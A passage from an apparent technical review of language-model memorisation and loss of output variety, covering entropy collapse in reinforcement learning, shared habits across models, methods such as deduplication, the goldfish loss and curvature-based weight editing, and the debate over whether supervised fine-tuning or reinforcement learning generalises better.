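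The "upper limit" in the table is part of clipping, a step that stops an update from changing a token's probability too much. With the usual limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6, but only from 0.01 to 0.012, so rare tokens can gain less in absolute terms. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the limit on increases lowers entropy and the limit on decreases raises it. Their theoretical analysis used random rewards, which favour no answer, so clipping can shift entropy even when the rewards give the model nothing to learn.

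*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that the covariance formula failed to predict the results of its experiments because clipping and entropy interacted. The two sets of results may be compatible, since Cui and colleagues switched clipping off when they tested the formula. The formula would then describe the effect of the rewards correctly but not fully explain ordinary training. *Exploration vs Exploitation* also questions whether entropy directly affects performance.

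Later work has focused on finer control of entropy. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) sorts updates by whether a token was likely or unlikely and whether its probability rose or fell. Two of the four combinations lower entropy and two raise it, so a developer can adjust the limits separately for each. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide based on practical experience, recommends Clip-Cov but reports that it did not prevent every collapse. In one group of runs without it, entropy stayed up but accuracy fluctuated. In another group, low entropy was a sign that the model was settling on good answers. The guide advises developers to read entropy together with test results, which seems sensible given how poorly the simple bonus worked.

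### Raters who prefer typical answers

A request for a joke has many good answers, whereas a mathematics problem usually has one right answer. Developers often train assistants on such open-ended requests by asking people to compare pairs of replies and rewarding the model for the kind they prefer. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that this training causes mode collapse, in which a model's replies become less varied, because people systematically favour familiar text. They report finding this "typicality bias" in human preference datasets.

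A little algebra shows how a mild bias could have a large effect. Preference training usually rewards good replies while penalising departures from the starting model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best compromise is:

final probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

Suppose raters also give each reply a bonus of α × log(starting probability), because replies that the model finds likely tend to be the familiar ones. For replies of equal quality, the formula becomes:

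final probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β)

Two equally good jokes might start with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 5 and the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12. Sampling from the original model at a temperature of 0.2 would have the same effect. The model can still produce the less popular joke, but users will rarely see it.

Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a remedy that doesn't change the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, gives the example of asking for five coffee jokes with a probability for each, then drawing one according to those probabilities. Asking for a list adds variety because even the most typical list of five jokes has to contain different jokes.

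Most of the variety gained from *Verbalized Sampling* may come from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) let models give up to 100 answers to simple questions and measured how much of the range of possible answers they covered. With a plain request for many answers, Llama 8B covered 92% and GPT-4o 93%. With the original *Verbalized Sampling* prompt, they covered 89% and 78%. This suggests that having models state probabilities adds little, though it does not contradict the explanation based on raters' preferences.

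Typicality bias is probably not the only cause. Preference training cannot easily explain why models from different companies share habits, unless their raters have similar tastes. The developers may have used overlapping data or trained on text generated by one another's models.

### Do different models give the same answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested 25 models in detail on 100 open-ended requests from real conversations. Each model answered every request 50 times at a temperature of 1. The researchers scored each pair of answers for similarity in meaning, with 1 for the closest match. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average for answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen produced an identical motto for a social media page.

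The study's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers in two dimensions and saw two groups, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

These similarity scores need a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues found that answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but caution that this is only a reference for the scale. Two descriptions of a phone case will resemble each other more than either resembles a poem, even if they share no original ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. Neither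 study collected answers from people, who might also favour a few ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers and the weaver in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. Some answers offered several metaphors. The effective number of metaphors was 6.2 when all of them were counted, but 1.9 among answers that gave just one. The original researchers supplied a set of answers from 43 models. The river appeared in 90.2% of these and weaving in 3.3%.

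The newer analysis therefore disputes the description of two clusters more than the lack of variety. It also shows that time was an unusually favourable example, because it produced the least varied answers from individual models of the 12 subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Changing the prompt reliably increased variety, so the models had not lost every alternative.

### A million poems

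Fifty answers to a request are too few to show much about a model's rarer ideas. Matthews and Hamilton collected about 1.13 million poems from 16 open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects, and had 19 models write the requests so that no single wording would influence all the results.

The poems were highly repetitive. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Ministral models opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". Other habits were specific to one model family. Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. Models therefore share some habits, but they do not all produce the same text.

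Across the full collection of rhyming poems, each model produced between 9,817 and 20,077 different pairs of rhyming words, even on a strict count that required rhyming lines to be close together. This ruled out what Matthews and Hamilton suspected when they first read the poems, that the models had memorised only a few stock rhymes. But the most common 1% of pairs made up between 31% and 50% of all the rhymes, compared with 12% in 1,442 published poems by people.

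The comparison with people exaggerates the difference. A larger collection contains more rare pairs, so 1% of its pairs is a bigger group and tends to cover a larger share of the rhymes. Matthews and Hamilton also point out that published poets are probably more varied than most people, and that the human collection has a different balance of forms and subjects. A fairer comparison would use random samples of 1,442 machine-written poems with matching forms.

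The models' own totals do not depend on that comparison. Matthews and Hamilton call the models lazy because they have large stocks of words and rhymes but seldom use most of them. Put more neutrally, the models give the rarely used ones low probabilities. Matthews and Hamilton recommend that people who want varied poems make specific requests, because the models' writing was more diverse for rare or unusual prompts.

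### Variety and performance on new problems

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, first circulated in 2023, Kirk and colleagues compared preference training with supervised fine-tuning. Preference training generalised better to new inputs but reduced the variety of the output. The models are now old, but the result shows that generalisation can improve even as variety falls.

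The number of attempts matters too. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and a harder one 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 17.5% to 45%. But given 100 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first. The trained model is better for a user who wants one good answer, but a researcher with a program that can check proofs might do better with the base model.

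Examples like this matter to a dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. In 2025 Yue and colleagues asked whether it only brings out abilities that a base model already has, which would limit what it can achieve. Cui and colleagues agree that there is a limit when entropy runs out, but they attribute it to the loss of entropy rather than to reinforcement learning itself. Their KL-Cov results show that preserving entropy can also raise ordinary accuracy, since the AIME scores are averages over 32 attempts and do not count a problem as solved after one success.

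These tests are still weak evidence about unfamiliar inputs, because the models were both trained and tested on mathematics. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) likewise found that faster entropy collapse generally went with poorer scores, mainly on mathematics and programming. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared prompts from inside and outside the subject of training. Entropy fell more slowly on prompts from outside it, so this kind of training reduces the variety of a model's answers less when inputs are unlike the training problems.

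More worryingly, the same study found that models with worse entropy collapse were also more poorly calibrated, that is, their confidence matched their accuracy less well. If a model is right 60% of the time but gives its answers a probability of 95%, a user cannot tell which answers need checking. Poor calibration could cause problems with unfamiliar inputs even if accuracy held up.

### Whether lost variety is a sign of memorisation

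A model may give one continuation a probability of 0.97 because it has memorised the passage, because it has worked out the answer to a new multiplication, or because developers rewarded it for beginning every reply in the same friendly way. The entropy can be 0.24 bits in all three cases, so it is not enough to identify the cause.

Researchers can tell recall from calculation by leaving the passage out of the training data or changing the numbers. They can detect a rewarded style by comparing the assistant with its base model, which should give the friendly opening a lower probability.

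Reinforcement learning gives a model little new information to memorise, because a right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit. For each batch, Cui and colleagues collected eight attempts at each of 512 problems, so the marks supplied at most 4,096 bits, or half a kilobyte. Even with a new batch for each of the first 200 steps, when most of the entropy disappeared, the marks would total at most about 100 kilobytes. A 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 3 gigabytes at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. A model could still memorise short answers to the training problems, but that would not explain why entropy also falls on prompts from other subjects.

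The *Skywork* report found that reusing the same attempts for several updates speeds up the collapse. It attributes this to training on outdated attempts, which no longer come from the current model after the first update, rather than to the memorisation that repetition normally increases.

Reinforcement learning might also make a model rely more on what it memorised earlier, since it strengthens answers the model is already likely to give. But it would strengthen a correct general method in the same way, because the covariance depends on how likely and how successful a token is, not on whether the token came from memorisation or reasoning.

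The metaphor of time as a river is the strongest case for a link with memorisation. People have used it for centuries, so it probably appears many thousands of times in models' training data. Preference training could have made it even more dominant. Like a proverb, it would score near zero for counterfactual memorisation. It might count as distributional memorisation, but none of these studies of variety tested that.

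Comparing models by size also shows no simple link between memory and mode collapse. Larger models can store more, so they should be more repetitive if a large memory causes mode collapse. In the poetry study, however, larger models tended to use a greater number of different rhymes (a correlation with size of about 0.74 on the strict count). The overlap in vocabulary between a model's poems was almost identical for the OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and highest for the two smallest Qwen3 models.

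Changes to a trained model can increase variety without removing its knowledge. Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, identified parameters that were important for creative prompts but not for ordinary ones, and made them slightly stronger. They asked six models to name words as unrelated to one another as possible. The altered models averaged the 94th percentile of human scores, compared with the 88th for models that only received a better prompt. People also rated the altered models' suggested uses for everyday objects as more original and surprising, but less useful.

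Schapiro and colleagues also report evidence that creative thinking and factual reasoning cannot be separated in a model's parameters. If so, deleting facts could reduce variety instead of restoring it. In the extreme case of the model with 16 memorised jokes, deleting 13 would leave it with only three.

Premise 4 therefore fails as a general claim. The collapse comes largely from how training redistributes probability among answers the model can already produce, though memorised commonplaces may be among the answers a collapsed model favours. A developer who wants more variety has better-tested options than reducing memorisation, such as changing the prompt or protecting rare tokens during reinforcement learning. Neither option would stop a model from reciting the familiar answer to an altered riddle.

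## Training models to memorise less

Developers could try to stop a model from reciting the familiar answer to an altered riddle by keeping it from memorising the original riddle. Premise 5 is that developers can reduce memorisation without loss of general ability, and several training methods aim to do so. To test the whole argument, researchers would have to measure how much each method reduces memorisation and how well the model then performs on both ordinary and shifted inputs. Much of this work aims to protect private or copyrighted text, for which performance on shifted inputs matters little, and researchers have seldom reported it.

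### Removing duplicate text

The simplest method changes only the training data. A program breaks each document into short overlapping strings and calculates how similar two documents are:

similarity = number of strings found in both ÷ number of strings found in either

If two news reports have 100 distinct strings between them and share 90, their similarity is 0.9, and the program might delete one. Comparing every pair of web pages this way would take far too long, so programs compare short numerical fingerprints of the documents. Gan and colleagues report that moving the whole process to graphics processors cut the time from weeks to hours.

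Removing duplicates reduces verbatim memorisation and tends to improve ordinary performance. In 2023, Gan and colleagues reported that models trained on heavily filtered and deduplicated web text could outperform models trained on curated collections, although the filtering may explain part of this. D4, a deduplication method from the same year, compares documents by meaning instead of wording. It sped up training and improved accuracy on later tasks. These gains fit the evidence that repeated text can damage a model's general mechanisms. A later method, SoftDedup, gives repeated text less weight instead of deleting it, because deletion can lose information.

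The survey's account of deduplication includes no results on shifted inputs. There is also reason to expect deduplication to have little effect on recitation, because thousands of web pages may contain the same famous riddle in different words, and a program that looks for matching strings would keep most of them.

### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Another approach keeps all the text but trains the model on only some of its tokens:

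masked loss = −(m₁ log p₁ + m₂ log p₂ + m₃ log p₃ + …)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gives to the first token, and m₁ is 1 if the loss includes that token and 0 if it does not. The model still uses the omitted tokens as context for later ones, but it is not trained to predict them.

Hans and colleagues proposed the goldfish loss, which skips tokens scattered through each passage when computing the training loss. If it skips 12 tokens of a 48-token passage, the model has to guess those 12 from general knowledge, even if it learns the other 36 perfectly. With a 50% chance of guessing each one correctly, it would reproduce the whole passage about once in 4,096 attempts. The goldfish loss must skip the same tokens whenever the passage recurs, or the model would learn them from later repetitions. Learning of general patterns should suffer less, because a word skipped in one passage still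 counts in many others.

By the same reasoning, a model that has learned three-quarters of the words of a riddle has probably learned the riddle's trick. The goldfish loss could therefore prevent word-for-word copying without reducing recitation much.

### Detecting memorisation during fine-tuning

In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) compared the goldfish loss with two methods of their own. They fine-tuned Pythia, Llama and Mistral models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on up to 5,000 examples at a time, for up to eight passes through the data. They then gave each model 12, 16 or 20 tokens of a training example and checked whether it reproduced the next 20 exactly.

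Memorisation rose steeply in the first few passes through the training data, often before the models performed best on held-out examples. A developer who stops training at the point of best performance may already have a model that has memorised much of its data. Slack and Al Moubayed looked for an earlier warning by counting how many sequences of four to six tokens in the model's continuation of a passage also appeared in the original, in any order. Passages with a high count on one pass were more likely to be memorised verbatim on the next.

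Their simpler method stops training when the average count passes 20%. The other adds a penalty to the loss for each short phrase that has become much more probable than it was before fine-tuning:

penalty = strength × [max(0, new probability − old probability − margin)]²

Suppose the margin is 0.1 and fine-tuning has raised the probability of a phrase from 0.05 to 0.65. The increase exceeds the margin by 0.5, so the penalty is 0.25 times the chosen strength. A phrase whose probability rose only from 0.05 to 0.12 incurs no penalty. A developer using this method has to run the original model alongside the new one throughout training.

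The six models in the comparison memorised an average of 18.4% of their training examples with ordinary fine-tuning. Early stopping reduced this to 8.3%, the goldfish loss to 6.0% and the phrase penalty to 5.4%. The penalty therefore cut memorisation by about 70% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Slack and Al Moubayed highlight its reduction of about 40% compared with early stopping.

Each method lowered performance relative to the best result from ordinary fine-tuning, by 7.8% with early stopping, 5.2% with the goldfish loss and 5.0% with the penalty. The penalty applies equally to phrases copied from one document and to standard expressions that the model ought to learn, which may explain part of the drop in performance.

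Slack and Al Moubayed tested models only on held-out examples from the same datasets as the training examples. Their results therefore show how much performance models lose on familiar kinds of task when they memorise less, but not whether memorising less makes them more robust to shifted inputs.

### Setting neurons aside for repeated text

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes a method that lets the model memorise but confines the memories to particular neurons. Most neurons are active for every sequence. Each sequence also activates only some of the remaining neurons, chosen by its identity number, so a repeated sequence activates the same ones every time.

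This arrangement works because training on other text keeps overwriting what the shared neurons have stored about a passage, but seldom changes the few reserve neurons assigned to it. Details of the passage therefore build up in the reserve neurons, which a developer can switch off after training.

In small models trained on simple stories, ordinary training reduced the loss on repeated passages almost to zero. With the set-aside neurons, that loss stayed comparatively high across a range of model sizes, which means the rest of the network had not memorised the passages. The method worked less well when half the identity numbers were wrong. It also failed when each sequence activated too large a share of the set-aside neurons, perhaps because more sequences then overwrote the same ones.

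The method needs consistent identity numbers, which are hard to assign to web text. Two retellings of a riddle would count as different sequences and activate different reserve neurons. What they have in common, including the familiar answer, would probably end up in the shared part of the network.

These tests of the method's settings measured the loss on repeated text, not performance on shifted inputs. But the design would suit a test of shifted inputs unusually well, because researchers could give one network altered riddles with the reserve switched on and then off, and nothing else about its training would differ.

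### Keeping facts in an external store

Karpathy imagined a small cognitive core that would look up the facts it lacked. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes a roughly similar model. After "Marie Curie was born in", the model might query a database for her birthplace and receive "Warsaw". The pre-training loss excludes the tokens of the returned fact, so the model learns when to query the database, what to request and how to continue from the answer, but isn't directly trained to memorise the answer.

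Throughout training, this model had lower perplexity on validation text than an ordinarily trained model. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, or the effective number of tokens the model is choosing between. The comparison may favour the new method, because a retrieved fact makes the text after it easier to predict, whereas an ordinary model has to supply the fact from its parameters. Lower perplexity is therefore weak evidence that the freed capacity improved the model's reasoning. It is no evidence about shifted inputs, because it was measured on ordinary validation text.

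Two later systems vary the design. *Co-LMLM* (2026) leaves the wording of the training documents unchanged, marks the factual phrases and omits them from the loss. Its search queries are lists of numbers taken from the model's internal state. *KARLA* (2026) makes 10% of lookups fail during training, so that the model learns to fall back on facts it has memorised when the database has no answer.

An external store would not remove most of the material that models recite. The store holds names, dates and other values that fit a database entry, whereas the ferry puzzle is a story with a method for solving it, and the coding models' preference for PyTorch's standard component was a habit. The store might also return a familiar answer when the prompt requires a different one. If the prompt's premise is that Google developed the iPhone, a lookup could still return "Apple", and the model would then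 recite from the database instead of from its parameters.

The table sets out the results for each method.

| Method | Memorisation | Ordinary performance | Shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | Less verbatim copying | Generally better | No results in the survey by Gan and colleagues |
| Goldfish loss, in fine-tuning | 18.4% to 6.0% of examples | 5.2% below the best | Not measured |
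| Early stopping | 18.4% to 8.3% of examples | 7.8% below the best | Not measured |
| Phrase penalty | 18.4% to 5.4% of examples | 5.0% below the best | Not measured |
| Set-aside neurons | High loss on repeated text outside the reserve | Not the subject of the tests described | Not the subject of the tests described |
| External store | No direct training on stored facts | Lower perplexity, helped by retrieved facts | Perplexity result covers ordinary text only |

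### Memory Dial: adding memorisation

Researchers can also study memorisation by increasing it. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, trained sets of models that differed only in a number α between 0 and 1:

loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × sharpened loss

The sharpened loss uses the model's probabilities after a temperature of 0.1 has exaggerated the differences between them. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 and its only rival 0.4, sharpening changes these to 0.98 and 0.02. The sharpened loss is then 0.02, compared with an ordinary loss of 0.51. If the two original probabilities are swapped, the sharpened loss is 4.1, compared with 0.92. The sharpened loss therefore penalises the model heavily whenever a wrong token is ahead.

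Zhang and Emami trained six models at six values of α, with three random seeds each. They used five multiple-choice benchmarks covering school science, physical common sense and similar subjects. From each benchmark, they mixed 50 items and their answers into the training text, repeated many times, and held back the other 950. Exposure to the 50 items was the same at every value of α, so only the pressure to memorise them changed.

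Accuracy on the seen items rose with α in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The slopes ranged from 0.03 to 0.38, or gains of about 3 to 38 percentage points over the full range of α. Accuracy on the unseen items stayed nearly level, changing by no more than 0.7 points for any model on any benchmark. GPT-2 Small, for example, scored 45.8% on unseen science questions at α = 0 and 46.1% at α = 1.

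This is evidence against a simple trade-off in which every additional memory reduces general ability. The evidence covers a small quantity of memorised material, far less than in the experiments where repeated text did harm.

The study lists OPT models with 250 million and 27 billion parameters, but the published OPT family includes neither size. This makes it hard to check the claim that larger models respond more strongly to α. The study also reports two scores for GPT-2 Small on unseen science questions at α = 0, 45.8% in one table and 63.2% in another, without explaining the difference.

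One of Zhang and Emami's measures of memorisation is also puzzling. They treat a *smaller* gap in perplexity between seen and unseen text as a sign of stronger memorisation, and report that the gap fell from 5.7 to 0.6 as α rose. Memorising the seen text should make it easier to predict and so widen the gap. The gap in their separate measurements of loss does widen, from 0.17 at α = 0 to 0.82 at α = 1.

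The study is also relevant to premise 4, because GPT-2 Small's output became less varied as α rose. The average overlap in vocabulary between ten continuations of the same prompt increased from 0.37 to 0.53. Zhang and Emami attribute the effects of α to the sharpened loss reinforcing predictions that are already confident. But in the example above, that loss exerts very little pressure once the correct token is ahead. And if two continuations really occur 60% and 40% of the time, the sharpened loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, which sharpening turns into 0.6 and 0.4. Based on the formula alone, output should therefore be *more* varied at α = 1, so the cause of the fall in variety remains unclear.

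The closest thing to a test of shifted inputs used SWAG, a benchmark in which the model chooses the most plausible of four ways to continue a description. GPT-2 Small scored 29.5% on the original items and 29.2% on altered versions at α = 0, 30.8% and 30.7% at α = 0.4, and 30.9% and 29.5% at α = 1. Zhang and Emami call the results inconclusive because the differences were small and followed no steady trend. The model also scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, so it had little performance to lose when the inputs changed.

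Even a clear result would not have settled whether models should memorise less, because α can only raise memorisation above its ordinary level. At α = 0 a model trains in the ordinary way, and higher values make it memorise more. Performance could stay the same when memorisation rises above the ordinary level but still improve or get worse when it falls below.

Researchers could use Memory Dial to test whether stronger memorisation of a question makes a model more likely to give the original answer when the question changes, a narrower issue that other experiments have not settled. They could train models on the original versions of 50 riddles at each value of α, then test them on altered versions and count the original answers. If the count rose with α, that would be direct evidence of the effect. Zhang and Emami did not test altered versions of the items their models had memorised.

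### Supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning

Changing the kind of training might also reduce a model's reliance on memory. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argue in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) leads models to memorise, while reinforcement learning (RL) leads them to generalise. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that can process images as well as text.

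One task was a card game in which the model must combine four cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13. For example, a jack, a king and two twos make 24 under the training rule, because 10 + 10 + 2 + 2 = 24. Under the test rule, the same sum gives 11 + 13 + 2 + 2 = 28, and a correct answer is (11 + 13) × 2 ÷ 2. The other task was to follow directions through a city. The model learned to answer with compass points and then had to answer with "left", "right" and similar terms. Further tests changed the colour of the cards or moved the routes from New York to other cities.

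Both kinds of training started from the same model, which had already had some supervised fine-tuning, and used equal amounts of computation.

| Task and change | Starting model | After more supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Directions as text, new terms | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
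| Directions with images, new terms | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Directions with images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered performance in every row, and reinforcement learning raised it. The scores don't justify the word "memorizes", though. Chu and colleagues define memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but here they infer it from falls in accuracy. A model that scores 1.3% with the new direction terms has probably kept answering with compass points, which would be a habit rather than a memory of particular examples.

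Reinforcement learning also worked well only under certain conditions. A program checked each answer, and when one was wrong, the model received that feedback and could try again. In the card game, training with up to ten attempts improved performance under the new rule by 6 points, compared with 0.5 points for a single attempt. Reinforcement learning failed completely without some supervised fine-tuning first, because the original model's responses were so rambling that the checker could find no answer to reward. It also could not restore the performance of a model that had already had too much supervised fine-tuning.

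### When supervised fine-tuning generalises

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, replied that supervised fine-tuning can generalise too, if the training is long enough, the data are good and the base model is capable. They trained base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning that always reached the correct answer, then tested the models on other subjects. The table shows average results from three runs with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

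| Point in training | Programming | Graduate-level science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% |
| After a quarter of the first pass | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% |
| After one pass | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% |
| After eight passes | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% |

After one pass, the model had improved modestly in two subjects and worsened in the third. By the eighth pass, it had improved in all three. Its answers became extremely long while performance dipped, then shortened as performance recovered. Ren and colleagues suggest that models first copy the length of the worked solutions and only later learn to check their work and change approach.

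When Ren and colleagues fixed the number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave a science score of 59.9%, compared with 46.8% for one pass through the full set. Performance clearly deteriorated only when they combined 16 passes with a constant high learning rate. Repetition normally increases memorisation, though they did not measure it. Early stopping at the first signs of memorisation could therefore end training before the broader improvement arrives, although Slack and Al Moubayed used different data from Ren and colleagues.

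The quality of the data mattered as much as the amount of training. When Ren and colleagues replaced the worked reasoning with short human solutions of mixed quality, the same model's programming score fell to 20.4%. Training on long reasoning about a simple number game, which contained almost no mathematical knowledge, raised the score to 43.8%. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse. Again, the small network was more prone to imitate the surface of its training data, and on one problem it repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of space.

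The fine-tuned models improved, but they also complied with harmful requests more often. In 67% of its responses to such requests, the 14-billion-parameter model justified complying with phrases such as "for educational purposes". The base model did this in 6% of responses, and a model trained on the same problems without the long reasoning did it in 31%.

Ren and colleagues also compared their supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, on the same problems and with the same number of updates. Supervised fine-tuning did better on all five reasoning benchmarks. They do not claim a general advantage, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and the result may depend on how they set the rewards.

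Other studies also suggest that how well supervised fine-tuning generalises depends on the data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) concludes that ordinary supervised fine-tuning can match or beat reinforcement learning when the data are suitable. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that the two methods usually learn from different numbers of solutions. When they matched the total number of attempts behind each method, supervised fine-tuning generalised as well as reinforcement learning, and with a carefully mixed dataset it did better. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that process images, accepts that reinforcement learning generalises better but tries to close the gap by filtering the supervised data.

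*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise suggests that poor generalisation may come from unfavourable training conditions. It cites evidence that fine-tuning on worked reasoning with varied prompts can outperform reinforcement learning. Varied prompts could plausibly help in the card game. If a king counts as 10 in every training prompt, the model can answer correctly without reading the rule, but it has to read the rule if the value changes from prompt to prompt.

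Ren and colleagues' reply tested a different kind of shift from the original finding. Chu and colleagues changed a rule within a familiar task, which made the trained response wrong. Ren and colleagues moved to other subjects, where checking one's work is as useful as it was in mathematics. A model could do well on new subjects and still fail when a rule changes, as the models trained on knights and knaves did when the two roles were swapped. Ren and colleagues' results therefore refute the general slogan but do not show how their models would handle a changed rule.

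Neither side measured how much of the training data the models had stored, so the dispute gives little direct evidence about memorisation. Reinforcement learning probably leaves most of what a model memorised in pre-training in place. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* reviews studies which found that it keeps a model closer to its base model than supervised fine-tuning does.

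## Removing or bypassing stored content in a trained model

Premise 5 is that developers can reduce a model's memory without loss of general ability. The most direct test is to remove some of what a trained model has memorised and see what it can still do. Because the models before and after removal share the same training, any difference between them comes from the removal.

In October 2025, the month of Karpathy's interview, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya et al., 2025) described a way to do this. The researchers work at Goodfire, and the company's summary of the research, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, quotes Karpathy's claim as an example of the questions to which the research is relevant.

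### Why memories look sharp one at a time and flat on average

Loss curvature measures how steeply the loss rises when someone shifts a trained model's weights (the parameters that multiply a layer's inputs). For a small shift of size d:

rise in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × d²

The curvature of the loss depends on the direction of the shift, meaning the combination of weights that changes. A shift of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 in a direction where the curvature is 100, but by only 0.01 where it is 2.

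Earlier researchers had found that the loss on a single memorised example tends to be sharply curved. Exact recall depends on precise values of certain weights, so a small shift disrupts it, while general mechanisms tolerate small shifts better. When Merullo and colleagues averaged the curvature over many examples, it was lower for memorised content than for general mechanisms. Each memory depends on its own directions in weight space, which hardly affect other examples, so the average curvature along them is low. Many examples rely on the same general mechanism, so its curvature stays moderate after averaging.

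Suppose a model has 1,000 training examples, one of which it has memorised, and its weights can shift in two directions:

| Direction | Curvature for the memorised example | Curvature for each of the other 999 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a rule that every example uses | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B: storage for the memorised example | 100 | 0 | 0.1 |

Direction B is 50 times as sharply curved as direction A for the memorised example, but 20 times flatter on average. Removing the direction that is flattest on average would therefore delete the memory and keep the rule.

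By the same arithmetic, the edit could also remove a rare skill. If only ten of the 1,000 examples needed the skill, and each had a curvature of 2 in the direction that supports it, the average would be 0.02. That is flatter than B, so the edit would remove the skill before the memory. Average curvature measures how much the training data as a whole depend on a direction, so it is only a rough guide to whether the direction stores a memory.

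### Cutting up a weight matrix

A large model has far too many weights for anyone to calculate the curvature of every combination. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which treats each weight matrix (a table of weights within a layer) separately. The edit has four steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each matrix, record the activity that enters it and the gradients at its output, which measure how the loss would respond to changes in that output.
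2. Find the main patterns in the activity and in the gradients, and the strength of each pattern.
3. Rewrite the matrix as a sum of components. Each component detects one input pattern and produces one output pattern, and its estimated curvature is the product of the two strengths.
4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the others to zero.

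In symbols, with input patterns v, output patterns u and strengths μ and λ:

W = sum of C_ij × u_i v_jᵀ over all pairs

curvature of component (i, j) ≈ λ_i × μ_j

Suppose a small matrix has two input patterns with strengths of 9 and 1, and two output patterns with strengths of 4 and 1. Multiplying each input strength by each output strength gives four components with curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 50. If the edit must keep at least 60% of this total, or 30, it keeps only the first component and deletes the other three. The choice doesn't depend on the coefficients C, so the edit can delete a component with a large coefficient if its curvature is low.

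In OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, the researchers applied the 60% cut to two matrices in each of three late layers. The calculation does not require a list of memorised passages, but the researchers used known memorised passages to choose the layers and the size of the cut.

### Earlier methods that need a list

Most earlier methods start from a list of passages to forget. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, compared 17 ways to reduce memorisation. They first planted errors in the training data of very small models. One model, trained on number sequences, memorised 34.7% of the planted errors and predicted new sequences with 97.0% accuracy.

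On the number model, a penalty during training almost eliminated the memorised errors but added four hours to the training time. Further training on the correct data removed them all in under half a minute and left accuracy at 97.0%, but the same approach took about an hour on a small language model. The researchers preferred their own method, BalancedSubnet. It learns which individual weights to switch off so that the loss rises on the listed passages and stays low on other text. This took six seconds on the number model and a minute and a half on the language model.

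In the number model, none of the methods raised accuracy on new sequences above 97.0%. The memorised errors had evidently done little harm to the model's handling of other sequences, which was also the case in the small addition network described earlier.

Pythia 6.9B could reproduce 89.3% of the known memorised passages before editing with BalancedSubnet, and 6.5% afterwards. Its perplexity rose from 19.5 to 22.7, so it predicted ordinary text somewhat less well. Another method reduced the share to 1.4%, but it took ten hours and raised perplexity to 34.6. Sakarvadia and colleagues did not test any of the edited models on shifted inputs.

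### What the edited model could still recite

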